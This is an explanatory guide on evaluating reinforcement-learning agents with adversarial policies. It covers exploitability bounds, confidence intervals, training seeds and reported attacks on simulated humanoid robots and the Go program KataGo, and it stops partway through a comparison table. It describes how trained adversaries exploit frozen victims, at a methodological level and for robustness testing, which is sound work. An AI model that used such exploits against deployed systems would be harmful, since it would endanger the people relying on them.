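# Reporting adversarial-policy evaluations of reinforcement-learning agents

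## What an adversarial-policy evaluation measures

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its policy (the rule by which it picks actions) to collect more reward. Researchers have used it to build agents that play Go and poker, control simulated robots and steer vehicles. They usually judge an agent by its average score over many test episodes or by its record against other players.

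In an adversarial-policy evaluation, the evaluator freezes a trained agent (the victim) so that it stops learning, then trains a second agent (the adversary) solely to beat it. The adversary's resulting strategy is an adversarial policy if it works through legal moves in the shared environment, without tampering with the victim's inputs.

Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Policies*, introduced this form of attack on simulated humanoid robots. Other researchers had trained the robots by self-play, which means practice against earlier versions of their opponents. In one contest, a runner tries to cross a finish line and a blocker tries to stop it. The ordinary blocker won 47% of episodes, while the adversary won 86% without standing up. It lay on the ground in a contorted pose, and the runner fell over without being touched. When Gleave and colleagues hid the opponent's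 position from the runner, the runner beat the same adversary 99% of the time. The adversary had learned to put its body in positions that disrupted the runner's control when the runner saw them, rather than to block.

Freezing the victim's policy makes the attack much easier to compute. While both players learn, each must adapt to an opponent whose policy keeps changing. When the victim's policy is fixed, it becomes part of the environment, and the two-player game reduces to a single-agent problem that standard reinforcement learning can tackle. Gleave and colleagues argue that freezing is also realistic, because developers of safety-critical systems commonly validate a model and then leave it unchanged.

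This test limits the adversary to legal moves, whereas most earlier attacks on such agents altered what the agent observes, for instance by adding faint noise to a camera image. Those attacks assume that someone can overwrite the victim's inputs, an assumption that *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calls highly impractical. For example, a pedestrian can step in front of a self-driving car but cannot alter chosen pixels in its camera feed. However, a victim that survives every legal-move attack may still fail if someone tampers with its sensors.

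The adversary should also not be a better all-round player than the victim, because its wins would then reveal little about the victim's particular faults. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, therefore looked for a cycle in which the adversary beats the victim, the victim beats an ordinary opponent, and that opponent beats the adversary. Their adversaries defeat a superhuman Go program but lose to amateurs, which is good evidence of a specific weakness in the program.

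### Average scores and the worst case

An average score depends on which opponents and starting positions the tester draws. If an agent fails in one situation out of ten thousand, a tester who runs a thousand random games has about a 90% chance of never meeting that situation and so reporting no failures. An opponent who knows about it may be able to bring it about in every game. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (2018) argued early on that standard testing is highly inefficient at detecting rare catastrophic failures and can create a false sense of safety.

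The gap can appear even without an adversary. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated delivery vehicle that had to reach its goal in at least 60% of missions and spend no more than 20 timesteps in unsafe zones. Over 1,000 missions with random layouts, it reached the goal 60.2% of the time and averaged 15.94 timesteps in the zones, and the developers passed it on to verification. That stage included 250 missions that began 0.2 to 0.3 metres from an obstacle. In these, success fell to 57.6% and the average time in the zones rose to 23.48 timesteps. With 250 missions, the drop in success could easily be chance, but even the average time in the zones was over the limit. The original result was also weaker than it looked, because many single missions could have exceeded 20 timesteps even with an average of 15.94.

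Matches against other strong agents do not settle the matter either. Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025), in *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, call these results unsatisfactory because strength in such games can be cyclic, as in rock-paper-scissors, so a ranking depends on which agents are included.

Self-play does not reliably test an agent against the worst case, even though the agent trains against an opponent that is also improving. Idealised versions of self-play converge to an equilibrium, a pair of strategies from which neither side can gain by switching. Real training runs are not guaranteed to do so, and a weakness that the practice opponents never probe can survive to the end. The robots that Gleave and colleagues attacked had trained for between 680 million and 1.36 billion timesteps, compared with 20 million for the adversaries.

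### Best response and exploitability

Game theory has an exact measure of worst-case performance for two-player zero-sum games, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. Write u(π, σ) for the victim's average result when it plays policy π and its opponent plays σ. The best response to π, written BR(π), is the opponent strategy that makes this result as low as possible. The game value, V, is the average result that a perfect player in the victim's seat can guarantee against any opponent. Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020), in *Approximate Exploitability*, take the difference for each player:

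exploitability of π = V − u(π, BR(π))

Exploitability is the gap between V, the expected score that perfect play guarantees, and the victim's expected score against its best response, the opponent best suited to beat it. A perfect policy has an exploitability of zero, and no policy has less, because none can guarantee more than V. In a symmetric game with no draws, where a win counts 1 and a loss 0, V is 0.5, so a victim that wins 3% of games against its best response has an exploitability of 0.47.

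When an agent plays both seats, researchers combine its two shortfalls in different ways. Timbers et al. and Rudolph et al. average them, while others add them and call the sum NashConv. The sum is twice the average for the same agent, so a score is ambiguous unless the report states which convention it uses.

Exact calculation is possible only when a computer can work through the whole game. Rudolph and colleagues did this for five games with millions of distinct situations, taking under two minutes for each game. Go has around 10^172 positions, so the evaluator has to train an adversary and hope that it comes close to the best response.

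Exploitability is also a poor measure of general strength. Timbers and colleagues point out that a strong chess agent with one losing line of play and an agent that always resigns are both maximally exploitable. The two differ in how hard it is to find a way to beat them, so Timbers and colleagues suggest looking at how much training an exploit takes. The result of an evaluation therefore includes the attacker's training budget.

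### The lower bound

Suppose that the evaluator has trained some adversary σ. The best response does at least as much damage as σ, by definition, so u(π, BR(π)) ≤ u(π, σ). Subtracting both sides from V turns the inequality round:

V − u(π, σ) ≤ V − u(π, BR(π)) = exploitability of π

If V is known, the evaluator can estimate the left-hand side by playing games, to within sampling error. The left-hand side cannot exceed the true exploitability, even if the adversary is crude. Any adversary that holds the victim below V therefore gives a positive lower bound on exploitability, and a more effective adversary raises that bound.

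If the attack fails and the victim does as well as V or better, the left-hand side is zero or negative. Exploitability is never negative, so the inequality adds no information in this case. The evaluation also gives no upper bound on exploitability, because that would require showing that no strategy does more damage than σ, and training adversaries does not show this, however many are trained.

An invented game makes the point concrete. A guard watches one of four gates, A to D, and an intruder picks one to enter. The guard wins if the two choices match. A perfect guard watches each gate a quarter of the time and wins 25% of games whatever the intruder does. An intruder who chooses evenly at random holds any guard to the same 25%, so the game value is 25%. The victim is a guard that watches A 40% of the time, B 36%, C 20% and D only 4%. Its exploitability is 21 percentage points, because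 an intruder who always enters at D gets caught in only 4% of games. An evaluator who does not know the guard's habits will find as much of this as the search covers:

| Gates the attacker tries | Victim's lowest win rate found | Bound on exploitability |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 36% | none (25 − 36 is negative) |
| A, B and C | 20% | at least 5 points |
| A, B, C and D | 4% | 21 points, the exact figure |

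When the search covers only A and B, the attack fails, and the faulty guard looks better than a perfect one, which would have won only 25%. When the search also includes C, the attack succeeds and the bound is true, but it understates the weakness by a factor of four. Only the last row measures exploitability itself, and the evaluator can know this only because the game has exactly four gates.

In practice, V is often unknown. The runner and the blocker have different tasks, and the experiment gives no win rate for a runner that plays perfectly. As Gleave and colleagues note, the rise in the blocker's wins from 47% to 86% proves that the runner and its ordinary opponent were not in equilibrium. But it does not show how far the runner falls short of perfect play, since some of the rise may be due to the ordinary blocker playing poorly.

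The second is that a learning attacker follows reward instead of working through a list of gates, so it has little to guide it if it never wins. In chess, Timbers and colleagues found that their attack beat a victim taken from early in its training, after 50,000 training batches, but not the same victim after 100,000 or more. They attributed the failure to the attack, because an adversary that could find no initial exploit never won and so received no signal to learn from. The attack failed even though there were readily available opponents that the victim could not beat. The victim's neural network alone could not beat Stockfish, a standard chess program, at the lowest setting, and with search added it could beat Stockfish only up to level 5.

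Holeček and Lisý (2026), in *NashDreamer*, show a sensible way to report a limited search. For each agent tested, they trained ten adversaries from each seat for 3,000 learning steps apiece, played each adversary for 100,000 games, and kept the most damaging. They sum the results over both seats, call the total a budgeted lower bound, and warn that it is comparable only with figures obtained at the same budget. Their best agent scored 0.168 on this measure in a 13-card version of the bidding game Goofspiel. Averaging over the ten adversaries instead of taking the most damaging one would have given 0.093, a looser bound on the same agent.

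The evaluation also includes a check for a failed search. If the trained adversaries do worse against the agent than the agent's own policy does from the opposite seat, the search has missed a stronger adversary, and the low figure is not evidence of robustness. This happened for two of the ten copies of that agent in the averaged version. Head-to-head matches in this game had shown no difference between the new method and the older ones, but the new method's figure here was 0.168, compared with 0.356 for the same learning algorithm without the new component. The spreads across copies overlap, so this difference is only suggestive.

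### The evidence bundle

An adversarial evaluation alone is not enough to justify accepting or rejecting a trained agent. Its result belongs in an evidence bundle, a set of evidence offered together to support a claim about the agent. For a safety case, Imrie and colleagues list a training plan, a development log that includes the reward function, the developers' own test results, and results from a separate verification team whose plan the developers could not see during development.

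Training records show what the agent practised on and how its reward rose. Ordinary test scores show how it performed in situations chosen in advance. An adversarial evaluation adds a search for this particular agent's mistakes. If the search succeeds, other people can inspect the games the agent lost and, if they have the adversary, reproduce them. Otherwise, the evaluation provides only a record of how thoroughly the evaluators searched, and its value depends on how complete it is.

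Evaluation reports are usually incomplete. Masters, Liu and Albrecht (2026), in *Rollout Cards*, audited 50 popular code repositories for training and evaluating agents and found none that reported how many runs had failed, crashed or been skipped alongside the headline score. They also re-scored stored outputs under different scoring rules, which changed the results by up to 20.9 percentage points. Their material comes largely from language-model agents, but the lesson also applies to adversarial-policy evaluations. If an evaluator reports that ten adversaries failed but omits that six of them crashed in the first hour, the result is evidence about only four. *ETA* (2026), a paper on agents for physical tasks, includes a table in a format worth copying, which lists each claim with the minimum evidence for it and what that evidence does not establish.

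Such a table would be useful after a failed attack, which tempts people to make three claims at once.

The most modest claim is that the victim resisted these adversaries. It covers only games already played, so a full description of the adversaries and a count of results are enough to support it. It can be true even when the adversaries were very weak, as it was for the later chess victims.

A stronger claim is that the victim resists this class of attack up to a given budget. This is a prediction about adversaries nobody has trained yet, with other random seeds and settings. Supporting it requires several training runs, a serious effort to tune the attacker, and evidence that the same attack finds a weakness where one is known to exist. Repetition alone does not help much, because every run can miss a weakness for the same reason. Timbers and colleagues ran the chess attack three times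 with similar results, but a missing learning signal would have affected all three runs.

An adversarial-policy evaluation does not directly test whether the victim learned the task as intended. The adversary gets its reward by winning, so training does not push it to expose faults that don't make the victim lose. Imrie and colleagues imagine a delivery vehicle that has learned to always drive in reverse. It reaches its goal and collects its reward, but may wreck the goods on board. Even an exploitability of exactly zero would not show that the victim learned the task as intended. A player who chooses at random in rock-paper-scissors cannot be exploited, but only ties on average with an opponent who plays rock every time. Support for this claim has to come from other evidence, above all from tests built around the purpose of the task. A successful attack can still count against the claim.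 If a runner falls over when it sees an opponent lying on the ground, it had not learned to run past opponents in general, however well it did against the ones it trained with.

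## What a count of wins and losses supports

The raw result of an adversarial-policy evaluation is a count of the adversary's wins, such as 36 in 50 games or none in 1,000. Dividing wins by games estimates the adversary's true win rate, the share it would win if the two agents kept playing indefinitely under the same conditions. Another 50 games would probably give a slightly different estimate. A confidence interval is a range of true win rates that fit the count reasonably well. At the usual 95% level, the method should produce a range containing the true rate in at least 95% of evaluations.

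Introductory textbooks calculate the 95% confidence interval as the observed win rate p plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, where the standard error over n games is √(p(1 − p)/n). This method gives misleading intervals for the counts that matter most when reporting a failed attack. If the adversary loses all 50 games, p and the standard error are both zero, so the interval runs from 0% to 0%, even though 50 losses don't prove that the adversary can never win.

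### Clopper–Pearson and Wilson intervals

The Clopper–Pearson interval avoids the problem by using the binomial distribution, which gives the exact probability of every possible count when games are independent and the win rate stays constant. For w wins in n games, the 95% interval has these ends:

- The lower limit is the win rate at which the chance of w or more wins is 2.5%. After no wins at all, it is 0%.
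- The upper limit is the win rate at which the chance of w or fewer wins is 2.5%. After nothing but wins, it is 100%.

Applied to four counts that Wang and colleagues obtained against the Go program KataGo, the definition gives these intervals:

| Games | Adversary's wins | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Strongest adversary against KataGo playing without look-ahead search | 1,048 of 1,048 | 99.65% to 100% |
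| Same adversary against KataGo searching with ten million visits (positions examined) per move | 36 of 50 | 57.5% to 83.8% |
| Same adversary against a later KataGo network trained to resist it | 0 of 50 | 0% to 7.1% |
| Earlier adversary against KataGo with a rule against passing too soon | 0 of 1,000 | 0% to 0.37% |

An adversary with a true win rate of 57.5% would win 36 or more of 50 games in only 2.5% of evaluations, and one with a true rate of 83.8% would win 36 or fewer in only 2.5%. These two rates are the limits of the 95% confidence interval for 36 wins in 50, and the width of that interval matters when the count is used to bound exploitability. If the players swap colours evenly, so that perfect play scores 50%, the estimated shortfall is 22 percentage points, but the lower limit of the interval supports a shortfall of only 7.5 points.

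The adversary's 0 wins in 50 games are only modest evidence that KataGo's extra search made any difference. Against the same network with a smaller search budget, the adversary won 119 of 2,050 games, or 5.8%. An adversary with that win rate would lose 50 games in a row about 5% of the time.

A common alternative is the Wilson interval, which contains every win rate within 1.96 standard errors of the observed rate. It computes the standard error from each candidate rate, not the observed one, so its width never falls to zero. With no wins in n games, its upper limit is 3.84/(n + 3.84). For 50 games that is 7.1%, the same as Clopper–Pearson to one decimal place. For 36 wins in 50 games, the interval is 58.3% to 82.5%, slightly narrower than Clopper–Pearson.

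The Wilson interval relies on a bell-curve approximation, which is poor for very small samples. After three failures in three attempts, its 95% upper limit on the success rate is 56%, while the Clopper–Pearson limit is 71%. If the true success rate were 60%, three straight failures would still happen 6.4% of the time. That is above the 2.5% allowed in each tail of a 95% interval, so the interval should still include 60%. Clopper–Pearson is safer when an evaluator has only a few observations.

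### When the adversary never wins

The bound for an adversary that never wins is simple enough to derive by hand. If it wins each game with probability p, the chance that it loses all n games is (1 − p)^n. The one-sided 95% upper limit is the value of p that brings this chance down to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

The one-sided limit is 5.8% for 50 games and 0.30% for 1,000. Both are lower than the figures in the table because a one-sided limit puts the whole 5% risk of error at one end, while a two-sided interval puts 2.5% at each end.

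Evaluators can report either a one-sided bound or a two-sided interval, but they have to say which. Wang and colleagues mention that another Go program, ELF OpenGo, won all 20 of its games against four leading professionals, and they give 83.16% as the 95% lower confidence bound on its win rate. That is the lower end of the two-sided interval, 0.025^(1/20). The one-sided bound is 0.05^(1/20), or 86.1%.

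The rule of three replaces the formula with 3/n. Taking logarithms of both sides of the formula gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, or about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. The rule gives 6% for 50 games and 0.3% for 1,000. It always overestimates the limit, usually only slightly, but it is useless for very small samples. With three trials, it gives 100%, while the exact limit is 63%.

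The same equation gives the number of games to plan. To put the limit below 1%, the evaluator needs 0.99^n to be at most 0.05, which takes at least 299 games. A limit below 0.1% takes 2,995 games. Both figures assume no wins; a single win in 299 games raises the one-sided limit to about 1.6%.

### Evaluation games and training runs

All of these limits apply to one finished adversary. Evaluation games are games between that adversary and the victim, used to estimate the adversary's win rate. A training run trains one adversary from start to finish with one random seed, the number that fixes the random choices made during training. Two runs of the same attack with different seeds can produce very different adversaries. Evaluation games therefore measure only how well a particular adversary plays against the victim, and it takes multiple training runs to estimate how often the attack produces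 an adversary that can win.

Suppose that an evaluator trains five adversaries, plays 1,000 games with each, and sees 5,000 losses. Each adversary has a win rate below 0.3%, by the one-sided limit. But the evaluator has only five observations of what the attack finds. With no success in k independent runs, the chance that another run succeeds has a one-sided 95% upper limit of 1 − 0.05^(1/k):

- about 63% after three runs
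- about 45% after five runs
- about 26% after ten runs

Playing a million games with each adversary would not change these figures. It takes 29 failed runs to put the limit below 10%, and 59 to put it below 5%. The evaluator also has to decide in advance what counts as success, for instance winning more than half of the evaluation games. Otherwise, the evaluator can count a weak adversary as a success or a failure, whichever is more convenient.

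A successful attack needs far less repetition than a failed one to be informative. A single adversary that wins reliably proves that the victim has a weakness, whatever happened in the other runs. But one success is little evidence of how easily the attack finds that weakness. If the attack is run once and succeeds, the two-sided 95% confidence interval for the chance that another run succeeds has a lower limit of only 2.5%, even if the resulting adversary wins all of its 1,048 games.

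The two sources of error also combine unevenly when an evaluator reports an average win rate. With k runs and m games per run, the variance of the average is roughly

B/k + W/(k × m)

where B is the variance in true win rate between runs and W is the variance in the result of a single game. Suppose that win rates average 50% and vary between runs with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Five runs of 1,000 games give a standard error of 8.97 points, and raising this to 10,000 games per run only reduces it to 8.95. Ten runs of 500 games, with the same total as the original design, bring it down to 6.4.

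Some researchers already report an interval for the probability that a new training run will succeed. In *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning*, Corazza, Kaminskyi and colleagues (2026) trained several kinds of agent on a simulated medical task, using 50 seeds for each kind. An agent could cause lasting recovery by visiting three gene sites in a set order that included the first site twice. A seed counted as successful if its agent triggered the recovery in most test episodes, after smoothing over recent checks. When all 50 seeds succeeded, the 95% Wilson interval was 92.9% to 100%, and when none did, it was 0% to 7.1%. These agents were not adversaries, but an attacker's training runs need the same calculation.

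The limit on another run's chance of success holds only for runs of the same attack, with the same algorithm, settings, training budget and victim. In the invented game with four gates, if an intruder who tries only gates A and B failed in a thousand runs, the limit for that attack would be 0.3%, even though the guard is weakest at gate D. The limit also holds only if the evaluator counts every run, including any that crashed.

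### Errors that make a count misleading

The binomial calculation treats each game as an independent trial. If both agents are deterministic and always start from the same position, every game is a copy of the first, and 1,000 losses give no more information than one. Drawing the openings at random helps only if there are enough of them. With 20 openings played 50 times each, deterministic agents produce only 20 distinct games, and the one-sided limit after no wins is 13.9%, rather than the 0.3% for 1,000 independent games.

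The remedy is to vary conditions that would naturally vary, such as starting positions and sides, and to report how many distinct games resulted. Adding randomness to the victim's moves would also make the games differ, but it would change the agent being tested. KataGo does not need added randomness because, as Wang and colleagues explain, it chooses moves at random, favoring those its search examined most, and the search also has a random element. If a victim is deterministic in use, the evaluator should say so, because an opponent who beats it once can repeat the same moves and win every time.

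Evaluators can introduce a different error when they choose which version of the adversary to report. During training, they save copies of it, called checkpoints, and play some games with each to find the best. The highest score is partly due to luck. If 20 checkpoints all have a true win rate of 50% and each plays 50 games, the highest score will be about 63% on average. Reporting that score as the adversary's win rate overstates the true rate by about 13 percentage points, and an ordinary confidence interval does not correct for this.

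An evaluator can avoid the bias by choosing the checkpoint on one set of games and reporting its results on a fresh set, or by choosing a fixed rule before training, such as always taking the last checkpoint. The size of the bias depends on the count of wins and losses. Wang and colleagues compared checkpoints on 50 games each, and the strongest won all 1,048 of its games. Even if those included the 50 games used to select it, the other 998 wins would put the lower limit on its win rate at 99.6%.

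Always taking the last checkpoint is also risky, because an adversary's performance can swing widely late in training. Corazza and colleagues checked their agents 501 times during training. For deep Q-networks that could see their last four observations, a common type of agent, 39 of the 50 seeds fell from at least 90% success to 20% or less at some point in the last 20 checks. An evaluator who tested only the final checkpoint could easily have underestimated an agent that had done well shortly before. If an attack seems to have failed, it is therefore worth testing earlier checkpoints too, then retesting any that do well on new games.

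Pooling games across adversaries hides the differences between runs. Suppose ten adversaries play 100 games each, and one wins 95 while the other nine win none. The pooled win rate is 95 in 1,000, or 9.5%. The interval around it is narrow, but none of the adversaries wins at that rate. It is more useful to report the ten results separately, along with the fraction of runs that succeeded and the win rate of the successful adversary. Here, one run in ten succeeded, which gives a Clopper–Pearson interval of 0.3% to 44.5% for the attack's success rate, and the successful adversary wins about 95% of its games.

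For example, in the medical task, one of the simpler types of agent triggered the recovery in 42.2% of its 2,500 pooled test episodes. Treating those episodes as independent would give an interval of about two percentage points either way. Corazza and colleagues also counted by seed and found that agents from 25 of the 50 seeds had learned to trigger the recovery in most episodes, while agents from 16 seeds did so in no more than 15%. The Wilson interval for 25 successes in 50 seeds is 37% to 63%, which better indicates what another training run might produce.

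An evaluator can legitimately choose the best of several adversaries to show how badly the victim can lose, as Holeček and Lisý did when they kept the most damaging of ten. The evaluator should still play fresh games with the chosen adversary, and should report every run if the claim is about how often the attack works.

### How many training runs are enough

Most research on how many seeds to use concerns comparisons between learning algorithms. *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017) describes ten runs of one algorithm on a simulated running task, with only the seed changed between runs. When the runs were split into two groups of five, the groups' learning curves differed significantly on a standard test (p = 0.0016), although only chance separated the groups. The paper also warns that some published results average only the best few of several runs.

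Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018), in *How Many Random Seeds?*, found a similar false alarm when they compared two copies of the same algorithm with five seeds each (p = 0.031). They also calculated the chance of the opposite error, missing a real difference. For two variants of that algorithm whose average scores differed by 1,382 points in a first trial, the chance of missing a true difference of that size was 51% with five seeds per variant and 19% with ten. They also found that a small first trial tends to understate the spread between runs. In one example, a researcher relying on a bad underestimate would plan seven seeds when 17 were needed.

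The number of runs rises steeply as the difference of interest shrinks. For a comparison with a 5% false-alarm rate and an 80% chance of detecting a true difference Δ, the standard formula is

runs per group ≈ 15.7 × (σ/Δ)²

where σ is the standard deviation between runs. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to further training of existing models by reinforcement learning, applies this calculation to its own measured σ of about 5 points. Detecting a gain of 5 points takes 16 seeds per group, 3 points takes 44 and 2 points takes 99. Attack runs can vary far more than this. If their win rates had a standard deviation of 20 points, an evaluator would need 16 runs per victim just to detect a 20-point difference between two victims.

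Counts of successful runs have a similar limit. Suppose an attack succeeds in all three runs against one victim and fails in all three against another. If the victims were equally easy to attack, a split this extreme would arise by chance one time in ten, counting both directions, so three runs each cannot reach the usual 5% threshold. With four runs each, only a perfect split reaches it.

A few runs can be enough for a rough estimate of one average. *CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for safe reinforcement learning, measured how the 95% interval around an average score narrows as seeds are added. Across its tasks, the distance from the average to either end of the interval fell from about 90% of the average with two seeds to 40% with three and 22% with five. Because each seed takes as much compute as the first, *CRAX* concludes that going beyond five is of little benefit on most tasks. It still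 uses ten for its main results, and warns that a task's results can look settled after a few seeds when they aren't, without the interval showing it. Extra runs are more useful for an attack that has never succeeded, where going from five to ten lowers the 95% upper limit on its success rate from 45% to 26%.

Ranking several algorithms takes much more computation. Jordan, White and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, used about 334,000 runs of each of eight algorithms on each of 14 tasks to approximate the true results, then drew small samples from those runs to see how often the usual confidence intervals were wrong. They tested the bootstrap, which resamples the observed scores many times and takes the middle 95% of the resulting averages. Depending on how they weighted the tasks, it needed at least 10, 50 or 100 runs per algorithm and task before its error rate fell to the intended 5%. They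 advise against relying on it for general benchmarks with fewer than 100 runs. Published comparisons often use one, three or five, so the researchers estimate that reliable intervals would take at least 20 to 50 times as much computation, and that finding the best algorithm could take hundreds or thousands of runs.

Their intervals had to hold for eight algorithms at once, which is harder than estimating a single win rate. Colas and colleagues, who compared only two algorithms, set the minimum for a bootstrap test at 20 runs. The bootstrap has a more basic flaw when an attack has failed every time, because it can only reuse scores that have already occurred. If five adversaries all score zero, every resample also averages zero and the bootstrap interval runs from 0% to 0%, whereas the exact upper limit on another adversary's chance of success is 45%.

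Most evaluators lack the computing power for even ten training runs of a large attack. Wang and colleagues took about 2,223 GPU-days to train the adversary that won all 1,048 games (a GPU-day is one day of computation on one graphics processor, here an Nvidia V100). Ten such runs would take about 22,000 GPU-days, more than their minimum estimate of 15,881 for training the victim. Jordan and colleagues suggest that researchers who cannot do enough runs should soften their claims and present the results as examples of what can happen. A researcher whose attack failed in all three runs would then report the three failures alongside the 63% limit for a fourth run.

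## Simulated robot contests: results by victim, training run and baseline

Gleave and colleagues attacked eleven victims in four contests. One adversary won 86% of its games while lying on the ground, but that result comes from one contest against one victim. Against some victims, an adversary did worse than an ordinary opponent.

The contests run in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. Each agent senses the position, velocity and contact forces of its own joints, and the position of its opponent's joints. You Shall Not Pass is the contest between the runner and the blocker. Kick and Defend is a penalty shoot-out in which the victim kicks and the adversary keeps goal. In Sumo Humans, two humanoids meet in a round arena, and a player wins by staying on its feet after the other has fallen. Sumo Ants is the same contest with four-legged bodies. The original trainers published the victims' weights, so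 anyone can attack the same agents.

In this black-box attack, the adversary could play the victim without limit, but the attacker could not read the victim's weights or activations. The adversary learned by proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm that keeps each update to the policy small. It trained for 20 million timesteps and received a reward only at the end of each game, positive for a win and negative for a loss or a draw. The attacker's settings came from manual tuning and a random search of 100 combinations on two of the four contests.

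One adversary took about eight hours to train on four processor cores, so it was practical to train five per victim, each from a different seed. Gleave and colleagues plot the median win rate of the five during training, with a band from the minimum to the maximum. A sixth run would have a one-in-three chance of landing outside that band. Their final win rates are for the best of the five adversaries, over 1,000 games. If they picked the best using those same games, luck would have added at most two percentage points to its win rate.

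### Results by victim

| Contest | Victims | Trained adversary | Random or motionless opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| You Shall Not Pass | 1 | Won 86%; the ordinary blocker won 47% | Won under 1% |
| Kick and Defend | 3 | Beat the ordinary opponents' win rates against most victims | Won as much as 30% to 50% |
| Sumo Humans | 3 | Victim 1 fell in 88% of games; won 62% against victim 2 and 45% against victim 3, both below ordinary opponents | Won under 1% |
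| Sumo Ants | 4 | Did poorly | Won under 1% |

The three sumo humanoids differ only in the random seed of their training. In this contest the adversary loses as soon as it falls, so it learned to kneel in a stable position in the centre of the arena. Victim 1 usually fell over while trying to tackle it. Victims 2 and 3 did much better against it.

The attack found a severe weakness in one of the three humanoids, but against the other two it was less effective than an existing opponent. The adversary's average win rate, which is 65% if all of victim 1's falls count as losses, would wrongly suggest a moderate weakness common to all three. Each victim played 1,000 games, so each win rate is accurate to within about three percentage points, and the differences between victims are far too large to be due to chance in the evaluation games.

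The ordinary opponent beat victims 2 and 3 more often than the adversary did, which proves that the search missed a better strategy. The lower bound on exploitability should then come from the opponent with the highest win rate, whether or not it was trained as an adversary. Both sides in sumo have the same task, so a perfect player would lose no more than half its games. The adversary's 62% win rate against victim 2 therefore shows a shortfall of about 12 points, but the ordinary opponent's win rate shows a larger one. The adversary's 45% against victim 3 is below half, so it does not show a shortfall by itself.

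The spread among the sumo humanoids also limits what the 86% result in You Shall Not Pass can support, because that game had only one pre-trained runner. The adversary's results ranged over 43 points across three copies of the sumo victim, so a second runner trained in the same way might have been much harder or easier to beat. A claim about runners trained by self-play would need tests on several of them.

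Gleave and colleagues attribute the poor results in Sumo Ants to the adversary having fewer joint positions with which to confuse the victim (15 dimensions, compared with 24 for the humanoids). That may be right, but a four-legged body is presumably also harder to topple, and the comparison does not separate the two explanations.

The sumo results also depend on a scoring rule. In the original contest, a player that fell before its opponent touched it got a draw. Gleave and colleagues counted such a fall as a loss, so that an adversary could win without contact. The change suits their purpose, but the victims had trained under the original rule, which penalized such falls less. Readers need to know about the change to interpret the 88%.

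### The rival explanation behind each control

An adversary's win rate has several possible explanations besides a specific weakness in the victim. Gleave and colleagues ran four comparisons that help tell these explanations apart.

The win rates of ordinary trained opponents show how often the victim loses without an adversarial attack. Comparing the adversary's 86% win rate with the ordinary blocker's 47% shows how much the attack added. Where a contest had several ordinary opponents, Gleave and colleagues used the one with the highest win rate as the baseline in their training graphs, which is the strictest choice. Using an average opponent would have made the sumo attacks look more effective than they were.

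The motionless opponent applies no force to its joints, so it tests whether the victim fails without any opposition. In Kick and Defend, the motionless and random goalkeepers won up to half of their games, so the kickers must often have missed by themselves. An adversary that won 50% there might have contributed nothing. In You Shall Not Pass, the motionless blocker won less than 1% of games. A humanoid with no control over its joints collapses, so this result also shows that the runner fell against the adversary because of the adversary's particular posture, not merely because something was lying in its path.

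The random opponent tests whether any unfamiliar behaviour would have disrupted the victim. Such a control is useful only if the opponent could in principle win. Random movement won less than 1% of games in both You Shall Not Pass and Sumo Humans. In You Shall Not Pass, this shows that unfamiliar behaviour alone was not enough to disrupt the victim. The result is much weaker evidence in Sumo Humans, because a humanoid that moves at random or not at all soon falls over and loses, whatever the victim does.

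The last comparison tests whether the adversary wins by physical obstruction. It blinds the victim to its opponent's position by replacing that part of its input with a fixed value typical of the start of a game. The blinded runner won 99% of its games against the adversary, but it did far worse than before against the ordinary blocker, whose win rate rose from 47% to 78%. Blinding therefore had not simply made it a better runner. The blinded runner is a different agent from the victim, so its results explain why the victim loses but do not measure how often.

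Gleave and colleagues also fitted a statistical model to the activity inside the victims' networks during games with an ordinary opponent, then calculated how probable the activity in other games was under that model. Games with the adversary produced the least probable activity. Activity was almost as improbable in games with the random opponent, which hardly ever won in You Shall Not Pass. Unusual internal activity is therefore not enough to make a victim lose, and a report that offered it as the explanation would need to include the random opponent's figures for comparison.

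### Retraining the victim

One defence is to train the victim further against the adversary that beat it. This reduced the adversary's win rate against the runner to around 10%. A runner retrained only against the adversary lost its ability to play against the ordinary blocker. Retraining against both opponents preserved most of that ability, but the ordinary blocker won 57% of games, about ten points more than before the retraining.

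The drop to 10% came from an adversary trained against the original runner. Playing an adversary unchanged against a different victim is a transfer attack, and it can fail just because the victim has changed. Gleave and colleagues therefore ran an adaptive attack, training new adversaries against the retrained runners. These won at least as often as the first adversary had. They used a different method, lying where the runner would trip over them, and they still beat the original runner. With only the transfer attack, the defence would have looked successful.

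*Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning* reports the same result in the video game StarCraft II, where the adversaries are bystanders in a battle. One defence kept the victim's win rate at 82% under attack, but the rate fell to 38% after the attackers retrained their adversaries and changed how densely they deployed them.

### Later attacks on the same contests

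A victim's measured weakness also depends on the attack algorithm. In *Toward Evaluating Robustness of Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Policy*, Zheng, Ma and colleagues (2023) argued that the 2019 attack explores badly because it relies on random noise in the adversary's actions to find a win. Their method also uses only black-box access, but it gives the adversary a bonus for bringing about situations that had not occurred earlier in training. The bonus can conflict with the goal of winning, so the method reduces the bonus's weight whenever the win rate falls.

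The bonus can reward new positions of the adversary's body, the victim's body, or both. In You Shall Not Pass, the adversary won 83.91% of games when the bonus included the victim's positions, and about 60% against the same victim when it counted only the adversary's own. The 2019 attack also won about 60% in the same experiments.

Jiang, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Disruption in Reinforcement Learning*, used a language model to write the adversary's reward. In each of four rounds, the model proposed four reward functions, the attacker trained an adversary on each, and the model chose the best as the basis for the next round. Their attack also beat their rerun of the 2019 one. The win rates from the three studies do not line up, however:

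| Study | You Shall Not Pass, 2019 attack | You Shall Not Pass, new attack | Kick and Defend, 2019 attack | Kick and Defend, new attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 original | 86% | | | |
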